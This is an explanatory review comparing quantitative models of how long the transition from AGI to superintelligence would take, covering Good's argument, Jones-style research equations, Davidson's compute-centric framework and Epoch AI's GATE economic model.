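# How long from AGI to superintelligence: the estimates of quantitative models compared

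## What the models estimate and the equation most of them share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at that work. Forecasters call the transition from AGI to superintelligence a takeoff, and several research groups have built quantitative models of how long it would last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that the length matters because faster progress in capabilities leaves less time for safety research, for deliberation inside AI companies and for society to respond. "AGI" is too vague to compute with, so each model substitutes its own milestone and measures takeoff from that milestone to a second stated one.

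### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good and his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotes. He did not estimate how long the explosion would take.

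The argument could not have supplied one, because it leaves out how much better each machine is than its designer and how long each round of design takes. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages a 5% improvement, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but the series levels off about 21% above its starting point. This is why Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject the word "unquestionably" and say the explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find or if something other than intelligence holds up the work. Even a real explosion would be slow if each redesign took ten years.

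In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made an early calculation that did produce a number. As Ord retells it, AI takes over the research behind Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing speed. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. Solomonoff got this duration by assuming two values that Good had left open, the length of the first step and the ratio between one step and the next. Much of the later work has gone into estimating those values instead of assuming them.

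The models fall into a handful of families. Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework of 2023 simulates AI taking over a growing share of cognitive tasks as chips and software improve. GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, models a similar process within the whole economy, including investment. The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, divides the time human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next by the speed-up from AI. Its successor, the AI Futures Model, simulates the automation of coding and then of research taste, which is skill at choosing, designing and learning from experiments. Models of a software intelligence explosion, several of them from the research organisation Forethought, hold the stock of chips fixed and estimate how far AI could get by improving its own software. Economists, starting with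 Aghion, Jones and Jones in 2017, have used growth models to study when automating research would make growth itself accelerate.

### Effective compute

AI improves when developers use more chips or better algorithms, and effective compute measures both in one unit. It is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company trains with ten times the computing power and uses algorithms that need a tenth as much for the same result, its effective compute rises a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude. The AI Futures Project, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), traces the idea to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain, and counted progress in algorithms as if it were additional computing.

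Cunningham and colleagues define efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given level of capability requires. In their example, matching the accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text took about 700 times less compute by 2026. That is roughly nine and a half doublings in seven years, or one every nine months. This is a narrow measure, and other estimates differ. For pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, the lowest estimates they collect are a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. The highest, for the whole training process, is a factor of 10 a year. Efficiency doubles every nine months at a factor of 2.5 and in under four months at a factor of 10. Even excluding small models, estimates of the current speed therefore differ more than twofold, before accounting for automation.

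Effective compute also differs from ability, so each model needs a further assumption about how much effective compute separates one milestone from another. Some abilities may not emerge however much effective compute grows. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute, with current architectures and training methods, would produce excellence in fields where nobody has a clear way to score the output.

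### The law of motion

For the software half of effective compute, most of the models borrow from economics. The economist Charles Jones proposed a semi-endogenous growth model in 1995: research produces ideas, and each further idea takes more research to find. Applied to AI software, it reads

dS/dt = k · R^λ · S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, measured as efficiency, and dS/dt is the rate at which it improves. R is research effort, and k is a constant that turns effort into progress. The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by S, which leaves the percentage growth rate on the left:

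growth rate of S = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

The equation includes the exponent λ (lambda) because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed.

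β (beta) stands for ideas getting harder to find. With S raised to the power −β, each doubling of software divides the growth rate by 2^β, if effort stays the same. At β = 1 a constant research staff would need twice as long for every doubling as for the one before. Software has nevertheless kept doubling at a brisk pace, and on this account the reason is that research effort kept growing too.

A takeoff depends on the balance between the two exponents, which is captured by a single number, the returns to software research (r). *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. The paper uses cumulative input because technology builds on all the work so far. Increasing a research staff from 100 to 200 people doubles the work done each year, but it does not immediately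 double the level of technology.

In Jones's equation, r is λ/β. Suppose research effort R grows at a steady rate g_R and software S at a steady rate g_S. Software's growth rate can hold steady only if R^λ grows as fast as S^β, so λ · g_R = β · g_S, and r = λ/β = g_S/g_R. In principle, one can therefore measure r from the two growth rates. If research effort doubled every twelve months and software every nine, r would be about 1.3.

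So far humans do the research. Now let AI do all of it. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort becomes R = C · S, where C is the computing power available to run them. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of S = k · C^λ · S^(λ−β)

Software now appears on both sides of the equation, with two opposing effects. Doubling S doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ. It also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. With C held fixed, growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but its growth rate keeps falling.

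Even in that last case, where r is below 1, software can keep growing quickly if computing power (C) grows too. When C grows at a steady rate, software growth settles at r/(1−r) times that rate. At r = 0.8, software doubles four times for every doubling of computing power. A model that includes growth in computing power can therefore reach superintelligence fairly quickly without self-sustaining acceleration. Models that hold it fixed leave out this route.

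The papers define r in different ways. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, the power to which software is raised once AI does the research. Both definitions put the threshold at 1, but they can give different values. For example, when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, r is 2 on the definition used here and 1.3 on Ord's.

The derivation also assumes that better software is equivalent to more workers. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and points out that it doesn't model the growth of intelligence itself. Davidson and colleagues address this by counting an improvement that makes AI smarter as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This is reasonable, but modellers have to guess how much smarter AI must become to match a doubling of efficiency.

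### From returns to months

Estimating a duration requires knowing how quickly successive doublings shorten or lengthen, as well as whether progress accelerates. The doubling ratio, b, is the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before it. If b is below 1, progress is accelerating.

In the equation, λ and β determine b. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The AI Futures Project instead counts doublings of the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI makes software research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the formula b = 2^(1/r − 1) for these doublings. The two ratios are equal when λ = 1, and they always fall on the same side of 1. When λ is below 1, one doubling of the multiplier takes more than one doubling of software, so a given b describes a gentler acceleration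 than the same ratio would for software doublings.

If the first doubling takes a time T, the second takes T·b, the third T·b², and n doublings take

T · (1 − b^n) / (1 − b)

or simply n · T when b is exactly 1. Let the first doubling take one month. (At the nine-month pace from the GPT-2 example, that would need AI to make research nine times faster.) The table has the total time in months for three values of b. With the AI Futures Project's formula, they correspond to r of about 2, exactly 1 and about 0.8.

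| Doublings | b = 0.7 | b = 1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 20 | 187 |

Ten doublings, a factor of about a thousand, take a little over three months at b = 0.7 and more than two years at b = 1.2, from the same starting speed. Going from ten doublings to twenty adds about three days at b = 0.7 and more than thirteen years at b = 1.2. Forecasters who expect strong acceleration can therefore disagree widely about how many doublings superintelligence requires and still report nearly the same duration. If they expect a slowdown, the same disagreement can change their estimates by years. Doubling T doubles every figure in the table.

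Holding b constant is a convenient simplification. Davidson and colleagues use the human population as an example of acceleration. Starting from about 200 million people in the year 0, successive doublings took 1,100 years, then 660, 140, 60 and 40. The ratio of each doubling time to the one before it varied between about 0.2 and 0.7. They also expect r to drop below 1 eventually in any real process, as it nears some physical limit, so acceleration is only one part of an S-shaped curve.

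### When the equation reaches infinity

If b is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a finite time, T/(1 − b). With b = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, that time is three and a third months, at which point the level of software in the equation becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

A famous example comes from population growth. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of population figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. The curve described population growth fairly well for a long time, but the population in the mid-2020s is only a little over eight billion. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, re-examined the claim with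 data up to 2023 and found that growth began to follow a curve of this shape around 1700. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online article about the 1960 paper, plots newer figures that diverge from the curve around 2000, and attributes this to the equation having no term for finite resources.

The singularities in AI models should be read the same way. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; the usual view is that the equation stops matching reality before then. It may still fit well up to that point, and because growth is so fast near the end, even a short period of good fit can cover an enormous range of capability. A singularity in the equation therefore indicates strong acceleration, but not where the acceleration stops. Its date is not a forecast of superintelligence, which is some finite number of doublings away.

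One reason for an early stop is that the doublings soon become very short, while the loop of AI improving AI includes steps that take time, such as training a new model. At b = 0.7, with a first doubling of one month, the tenth doubling takes a little over a day and the twentieth about fifty minutes. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and proves that a singularity is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If it has any minimum above zero, only finitely many trips fit before a given date, so growth can still be faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Suppose, for example, that every doubling needs one trip and no trip can take less than a week. Ten doublings then take 3.9 months instead of 3.2, and twenty take 6.2 months instead of 3.3.

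Some measures can also go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before making a mistake. It becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%, but a system can be perfectly reliable at a narrow task without being especially intelligent.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Nobody knows r, λ, β or the initial speed with much precision, so several of the models use Monte Carlo simulation to produce a distribution of durations. The model is run thousands of times, with the uncertain inputs drawn at random from ranges the modellers consider plausible. The share of runs in which the takeoff lasts less than a year, for example, is the model's probability of that outcome.

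If the first doubling in the earlier example takes one month and b is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.7 and 1.2, half the runs finish ten doublings within about 8 months. The fastest tenth take less than 4 months and the slowest tenth more than 20, and this long tail of slow runs raises the average to 10. A modest uncertainty about b therefore produces a fivefold uncertainty about time. The ranges are also partly a matter of judgement. The AI Futures Project writes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

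## The compute-centric framework: from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Tom Davidson's 2023 study of takeoff speeds for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. His median estimate is about three years. This period ends roughly where the one from AGI to superintelligence begins. Davidson estimated that the second period would take less than a year, but gave a much shorter argument for that estimate.

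Davidson put most of his effort into the period before AGI because he thinks the bigger disagreement is about how quickly AI that is below human level, but already hugely useful, reaches human level. He built on Cotra's biological anchors report, which had assumed steady progress in chips and algorithms. His main change was to let AI speed up both before it reaches AGI.

### The two milestones

The framework measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100% of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. For a plumber, this includes working out what is wrong and deciding what to do next, but not the physical labour. Each task is weighted by its economic value in 2020, which is the amount people earned while doing it.

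"Readily" means organisations would profit from adapting their software and workflows to the AI, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means there is enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. Davidson's definition of AGI is slightly weaker, since it requires only one copy that can perform all the tasks. The distinction usually changes his results by less than a year, because by the time AI can do a task there is nearly always enough computing power to run it widely.

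Both milestones describe what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a shorter post about the study, Davidson guesses that AI would take about ten years to go from being used for 20% of economic tasks to being used for over 95%, if it is aligned with human intentions.

Davidson calls the choice of 20% as a starting point "fairly arbitrary", but thinks that much lower or higher figures would be worse. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes such as driving, and at 50% it might already be transforming the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so at 20% AI could add about $10 trillion a year. This is a sensible defence of 20% as the point where AI becomes a major economic force, but the duration still depends heavily on the choice. *Takeoff speeds update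 crunch time*, an early 2025 reworking of the model, puts Davidson's central estimate of the distance from 1% to 20% at two orders of magnitude of effective compute. Starting at 1% would therefore increase the total distance to 100% by half.

### How the loop works

Davidson calls his simulation the Full Takeoff Model. As Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, Epoch AI wrote the code and built a website where anyone can change the inputs. The simulation moves forward in small steps of time. At each step it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run:

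effective compute = software × computing per dollar × dollars spent on the run

This figure determines the share of tasks that AI can automate. AI then does those tasks in research and the rest of the economy. More research improves software and chips, and higher output pays for more chips. All three quantities on the right-hand side go up, so the next training run has more effective compute and AI automates more tasks.

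Human investment also drives the loop, especially after "wake-up", Davidson's term for the point when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks and investors realise how much money is at stake. From then on, the people and equipment in chip research grow at 17% a year instead of 4%, and the number of people in software research grows at 25% instead of 20%. The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips also rises rapidly until it reaches a cap. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that a surge of investor interest was still speculation when Davidson released the study in January 2023.

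Davidson modeled how research spending leads to progress by fitting semi-endogenous growth equations to historical data. Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research produced about five doublings of computing per dollar. For software, the figure was about 1.25 doublings. This is the r defined earlier, and it is above 1, but it relies on an estimate of past software spending that Davidson calls "shaky".

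The effect of automation depends on how far AI can make up for scarce human labour. If AI automates a share x of tasks, people can concentrate on the others, which multiplies output by 1/(1−x). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did. This raises output further, but the remaining human tasks limit the gain. Under Davidson's best guess about the strength of this limit, even unlimited AI labour could multiply output by at most 1/(1−x)³.

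| Share of tasks automated | Smallest multiplication of output | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

The same formulas apply to research. The full model adds a further limit, because some of the work requires equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. In software research, this equipment is experiment compute, the chips researchers use to test ideas. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up chip research about a hundredfold.

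### The distance: four orders of magnitude

Davidson's best guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 operations (single steps of arithmetic), and that training AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10^32. He calls the ratio between them, 10,000, the effective FLOP gap. No one can measure this gap directly, and his evidence about its size conflicts.

Progress in language models suggests that going from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks takes a large increase in effective compute. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, an increase of about five orders of magnitude. Another researcher's extrapolation of test results implies that future GPT models would need about four orders of magnitude more compute to solve the hardest benchmark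 than the easiest. Real jobs vary more than benchmarks do, so the gap for them may be wider.

Comparing brain sizes gives a narrower gap in training compute. Among humans, a 10% larger brain is associated with roughly five extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolates from this, "heroically" in his words, that a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, which seems enough to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks. An AI model ten times larger needs about a hundred times as much training compute, so this comparison puts the gap at two orders of magnitude.

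Davidson acknowledges a serious weakness in the comparison with brains, which is that it treats intelligence as a single scale. In *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text of the study, he notes that someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, but calculators can. Machines can therefore take over many tasks long before they match people at the rest, which widens the gap between 20% and 100%. But the tasks within a job are hard to separate, so an AI may have to be almost good enough to do the whole job before it can take over a fifth of it, which narrows the gap.

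Davidson settled on four orders of magnitude and considered anything from one to eight plausible. At a steady pace, that range alone would make the longest takeoff eight times as long as the shortest.

### From distance to years

The simplest estimate divides the distance by a speed. In a worked example, Davidson lets spending on the largest training run grow at a continuous rate of 30% a year, computing per dollar at 40% and software at 40%. Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add up, to 110% a year. His example covers six orders of magnitude and takes 13 years. For a gap of four, the time t follows from

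e^(1.1·t) = 10,000, so t = 9.2 / 1.1 = 8.4 years

Davidson also has a toy version in which AI speeds up the work. Progress is 1/(1−x) times as fast once AI has automated a share x of tasks, and each further equal share of tasks takes the same number of orders of magnitude to automate. Progress is thus 1.25 times as fast at 20% automation, twice as fast at 50% and ten times as fast at 90%. The time from 20% to 100% is proportional to 0.8 without the speedup and to 0.32, the area under 1−x between 0.2 and 1, with it. The takeoff is therefore 2.5 times as fast and takes 3.4 years instead of 8.4.

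Most of those 3.4 years come early. Going from 20% to 50% takes about two years, and going from 50% to 90% takes fifteen months. Going from 90% to 100% takes under three weeks, compared with about a year without AI's help. The toy version exaggerates how fast the final stretch goes, because its speed becomes infinite at 100%. In the full model, equipment and experiment compute keep the speed finite.

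Davidson's own estimates went through several stages:

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Toy model, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full model with automation, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Full model with automation, median of the Monte Carlo simulation | 3 |

The 8-year estimate comes from dividing a gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute by an average growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year. Growth starts at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, then slows to 0.4 once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. The full model adds bottlenecks to human investment, which raises the estimate to 12 years. Automation then reduces it to 5 years, a speed-up close to the 2.5-fold one in the toy version.

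### The median and the spread

The Monte Carlo simulation has 10,000 runs, with inputs drawn from the range between Davidson's conservative and aggressive values. He redraws any combination that implies AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This excludes cases where AGI is easy to train but the gap is large, which lowers the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about 4 years. The median takeoff falls further, to 2.9 years, because the simulation allows for the possibility that AI research may be easier to automate than other work. In that case, AI is already speeding up its own development considerably by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy.

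The table gives the results in years for only the runs that reach full automation by 2100. In the middle column, both milestones refer to tasks in software and chip research. The last column covers the whole economy again, but with a much lower training requirement for AGI, a median of about 10^31 operations.

| Percentile | Whole economy | AI research | Whole economy, easier AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
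| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 |

The training requirement for AGI affects the duration more than any other input, followed by the size of the gap. If the requirement is low, the gap can't be very large, and developers reach 20% while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. They can then cross much of the gap by using a larger share.

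*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the website's mathematical guide, gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045, compared with 2.9 years and 2043 in the study. The most likely reason is that the figures come from different versions of the model. Epoch AI was still developing the model when it launched the site, and the site measures training requirements with 2022 algorithms, while the study uses 2020 ones. The difference in takeoff length is small compared with the range of estimates, which runs from under one year to more than twelve.

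Davidson's personal estimate has the same median, 3 years, but an even wider range. He gives a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than about four months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20 years. The short end accounts for a possible sudden jump in AI's abilities, which the simulation leaves out, and the long end for possible delays in gathering data and putting AI to work.

### Newer data on compute and algorithms

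Progress soon exceeded the rates used in the original model. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* replaced them with later figures from Epoch AI, in which training compute grows four- to fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute therefore grows about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original. That is 1.08 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.4, so growing by four orders of magnitude would take 3.7 years instead of ten, without any help from AI.

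With this change, the model's date for full automation moved from 2040 to late 2034. The update then lowered the training requirement for AGI from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, which brought the date to late 2028. The second change is much more debatable because it depends on a judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure the update describes as hard to ground in evidence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) likewise finds that newer data bring the model's median date for AGI to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

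The duration changed much less than the date. The updated model takes two to three years, instead of four, to go from wake-up to full automation, a somewhat longer interval than Davidson's. This is probably because the original already assumed investment would surge after wake-up, so the new data mostly shorten the period before it.

### Davidson's estimate for the time after full automation

Davidson defines superintelligence as AI that "very significantly surpasses humans" at essentially all cognitive tasks. His best guess is that it would follow AGI in less than a year, unless people deliberately slowed down. His main reason is that AGI would suddenly increase the labour in software research, by more than tenfold on his estimate. The AIs would also work without rest and might think much faster than people. Software was already doubling about once a year through human effort, so he concludes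 that the first doubling after AGI would take a month or less. He puts about a 65% probability on software then improving faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. He also expects the stock of chips to be growing rapidly by then, because earlier AI would have helped to design and manufacture them.

The tenfold increase in labour is a conservative estimate by Davidson's own numbers. If a training run of 10^36 operations lasts four months, it needs chips that perform about 10^29 operations a second. One AGI needs about 10^16, so the same chips could run ten trillion copies. Even the smaller number of chips needed under the update's lower training requirement could run two billion. But Davidson warns that if AGI takes less than 10^28 operations to train, there may be too few copies to speed up research much.

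The one-month doubling is less certain. Ten times the labour gives less than ten times the speed, because some work is duplicated. The estimate also depends on the starting speed. The full model assumes that software for training AGI doubles only every 2.5 years, so research ten times as fast would take three months to double it. Epoch AI's later figure of a threefold improvement a year supports Davidson's faster assumption.

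The Full Takeoff Model supports the estimate only in part. It has no milestone for superintelligence, so the Monte Carlo simulation gives no distribution for this interval. It does track software. A year before full automation, software is doubling every two and a half months in the median case. The number of AGIs typically reaches ten billion within two years of training the first. Both results make a rapid increase in AI labour plausible, but neither determines how much better than humans the AI would be.

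Turning this pace into Davidson's estimate of "less than a year" requires a guess about how far superintelligence lies beyond AGI. If it is as far as AGI lies beyond the 20% milestone, the gap is another factor of 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings. At one month each, these take 13 months. If r stays at Davidson's 1.25 and extra researchers do not get in each other's way, the doublings speed up and the total is about six and a half months. If r has fallen to 0.8 by then, the total is about four years, unless more chips make up for it. Davidson acknowledges that software progress may have become much harder by that point, or that experiments and long training runs may hold it up, but he still expects less than a year.

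In the updated model, this interval takes one to two years, and effective compute grows by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. Even this pace may be too fast. According to *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, the simulation appears to treat training runs as instantaneous, so each new algorithm immediately improves the best AI. If each generation took three months to train, only four would fit into Davidson's year, and each would need ten times the effective compute of the previous one to add another four orders of magnitude.

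## GATE: growth after full automation

Davidson's framework has no milestone beyond full automation. The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, builds on that framework but simulates the whole economy, including the decades after AI becomes able to do every task. For those decades, it estimates rates of economic growth but not how far AI surpasses people, so it gives no date for superintelligence. It does show what would drive or limit growth once AI can replace human labour.

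### Compute and algorithms

Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, divide the model into three modules. The first turns money into effective compute. The money can pay for more chips, for research into better chips or for research into better algorithms. Research follows the law of motion given earlier, with two changes. For software,

growth rate of S = k · (research spending)^λ · S^(−β) · (share of possible progress still to come)

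The last factor, which is new, falls from 1 to 0 as software approaches a maximum, by default 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency. GATE measures this progress in orders of magnitude, so a hundredfold improvement covers half the distance to the maximum. Chips have a similar ceiling, at 100,000 times their 2025 performance per dollar.

GATE also uses money instead of researchers as the input. The default λ is 0.14, partly because extra spending drives up the price of research. A thousandfold increase in spending therefore makes software improve only about 2.6 times as fast.

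Epoch AI's documentation lists returns to research (r, defined as λ/β) of 1.25 for software and 5.2 for chips, close to Davidson's values. The technical paper's separate values for λ and β imply only 0.44 for software, because Epoch reduced λ to account for the effect on prices but did not change β. If spending were a thousand times higher and software were already a hundred times as efficient, software would improve by about 55% a year with the documentation's value and 21% with the technical paper's.

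Expanding the stock of chips quickly also costs extra. If x is the number of chips bought in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the bill is

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8

times the value of that stock at normal prices. Buying 10% of the stock costs 1.3 times the normal price. Replacing the 30% of chips that wear out each year costs 2.3 times the normal price, and buying as many chips as already exist costs ten times. At the model's starting values, raising spending a hundredfold, from $200 billion a year to $20 trillion, buys chips only about four times as fast.

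### From effective compute to automated tasks

The second module sets the share of tasks that AI can do. Unlike Davidson's measure, it covers physical tasks as well as cognitive ones. The share starts at 10%, which Epoch chose to match what the world already spends on computing. It stays there until effective training compute passes a threshold, and then follows

share automated = 10% + 90% × (orders of magnitude above the threshold) / 6

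until it reaches 100%. Full automation takes 10^36.5 operations by default, a figure from Cotra's biological anchors report. The threshold is about 10^30.5, so each order of magnitude in between automates another 15% of tasks.

AI can also make up for limited training by using more computing power when it runs, for example to reason for longer. Two extra orders of magnitude of computing power at that stage count as one extra order of magnitude of training, up to a maximum gain of two and a half orders of magnitude. With this gain included, automation starts to rise at a training run of about 10^28 operations and is complete at about 10^34.

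These starting values explain much of GATE's speed. The largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25 operations, but the model begins with enough chips to perform 10^28 operations a year. A single decision-maker who put all of them into one training run would reach the threshold in about a year. In reality, competing companies own the chips and use them for many other things.

In GATE, "digital workers" run on the computing power left over from training. Matching one human worker takes at least 10^15 operations a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. A task that AI can do only by running for longer can take up to 100,000 times as many operations.

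### The planner's economy

The third module is a standard growth model, in which

output = A · (labour)^0.65 · (capital)^0.35

A is the general level of technology, which GATE holds constant. Labour combines human and digital workers across all tasks:

labour = (average over all tasks of (workers on the task)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The default ρ (rho) is −0.65. Because it is negative, the tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of workers on a few of them holds back the whole economy, which economists call a Baumol effect. Workers whose tasks AI takes over move at once to tasks it can't yet do, unless the user turns this reallocation off.

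A single imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in ordinary capital, chips and research. The planner also divides computing power between training and running AI. It chooses these amounts to maximise people's satisfaction from consumption over all future years, counting satisfaction about 5% less for each year of delay. When a person's consumption doubles, an additional dollar of consumption is worth only 37% as much to them.

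The planner knows from the start that AI will eventually do everything, and invests accordingly. GATE has over forty parameters and no exact solution, so a computer searches for the best year-by-year plan, using what Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* calls a "clunky variant of gradient descent".

According to Epoch's documentation, the parameters that matter most are the training requirement, the width of the range over which automation rises, and the returns to chip and software research. The table lists the ranges for some of the main settings.

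| Setting | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for full automation | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Width of the automation range, as a share of the distance from 2025's largest training run to full automation | 55% | 40% to 80% |
| Dependence between tasks (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
| Exponent in the cost of expanding chips | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Maximum software efficiency, compared with 2025 | 10,000 | 50 to 10^8 |

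### The default run

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports the main results of the default run. The date of full automation is a rougher figure from *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), an episode of Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin's podcast in which the two economists tried out GATE.

| Point in the run | Result |
|---|---|
| 2025 | $25 trillion of AI investment, 24% of world output |
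| 2027 | World output grows 23% |
| AI can do 30% of tasks | Growth above 20% a year |
| AI can do 50–70% of tasks | Growth above 30% a year |
| AI can do all tasks | About 2035 or 2040 |

Growth of 23% in 2027 suggests that AI can do roughly a third of tasks by then. Under the model's equations, if AI provides unlimited labour for the tasks it can do, going from 10% to 30% of tasks lets people concentrate on fewer tasks and multiplies the economy's labour by 1.9. If that happens over three years and capital keeps pace, output grows about 24% a year.

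Epoch AI's launch announcement, also titled *GATE* (2025), gives a broader range for growth during automation, from 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, or 6% to 60%. The acceleration takes roughly a decade. Even under assumptions Epoch considers conservative, AI can do most tasks within two decades.

GATE's figure of $25 trillion for investment in 2025 was far too high. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had capital spending of about $410 billion in 2025, and expected $725 billion in 2026. The 2025 total is about a sixtieth of the model's figure, and some of it was unrelated to AI. As of December 2026, the model's growth figure for 2027 is still untested, but the investment that produces that growth in the model has not happened. In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho had already called 23% growth "extremely unlikely", and Benzell and Fradkin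 put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand.

Epoch's documentation attributes the mismatch to the planner, who chooses the best possible investment from the first year, regardless of actual spending. Potlogea and Ho add that real companies may capture only part of the benefits of their research, or may expect regulation and taxes to reduce their profits. They say they don't know the main cause and that investors may see something the model has left out, but they still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. This evidence is weak because the planner, unlike real investors, knows full automation is coming.

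### After full automation

GATE measures the capability of AI by the share of human tasks it can do, which can't go above 100%. Once AI can do every task, more effective compute can provide more digital workers, but none of them can do anything a person couldn't. Further training therefore has no benefit in the model, and the computing power devoted to it falls to zero. Epoch warns in its documentation that GATE is "likely to make poor predictions" close to and after full automation, partly because further training might in reality let AI do valuable work that people can't do.

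In GATE's equations, more training after full automation can only reduce the computation needed to run the hardest tasks, which is still very large if AI first reached full automation by running for longer. Once the training run reaches 10^36.5 operations, further training would achieve nothing, so there is no second milestone from which to measure a takeoff. The model's one-year steps would also be too coarse to show a takeoff that lasted only months.

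After full automation, the economy keeps growing because it can manufacture labour. Before then, adding chips and factories helps less and less as human workers become scarce. Afterwards, doubling both computing power and ordinary capital doubles output. Economists call this AK growth, and it can continue at a steady rate. Better chips and algorithms raise the rate at first by making digital workers cheaper, but this boost fades as both technologies approach their limits.

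The planner's preferences also limit growth. In a model like this, consumption per person grows at

(return on investment − 5%) / 1.45

Growth of 30% a year thus requires investments that return nearly 50% a year, after subtracting the extra costs of building quickly. With lower returns, the planner would rather consume more now.

Heat eventually limits computing power in GATE. The model allows at most 2 × 10^38 operations a year, which assumes very efficient chips using 1% as much energy as the Earth gives off as heat. With software at its maximum, this is enough for 2 × 10^18 digital workers even on the hardest task, more than 500 million times the human workforce. Once computing power reaches the limit, only ordinary capital can still increase, so growth fades.

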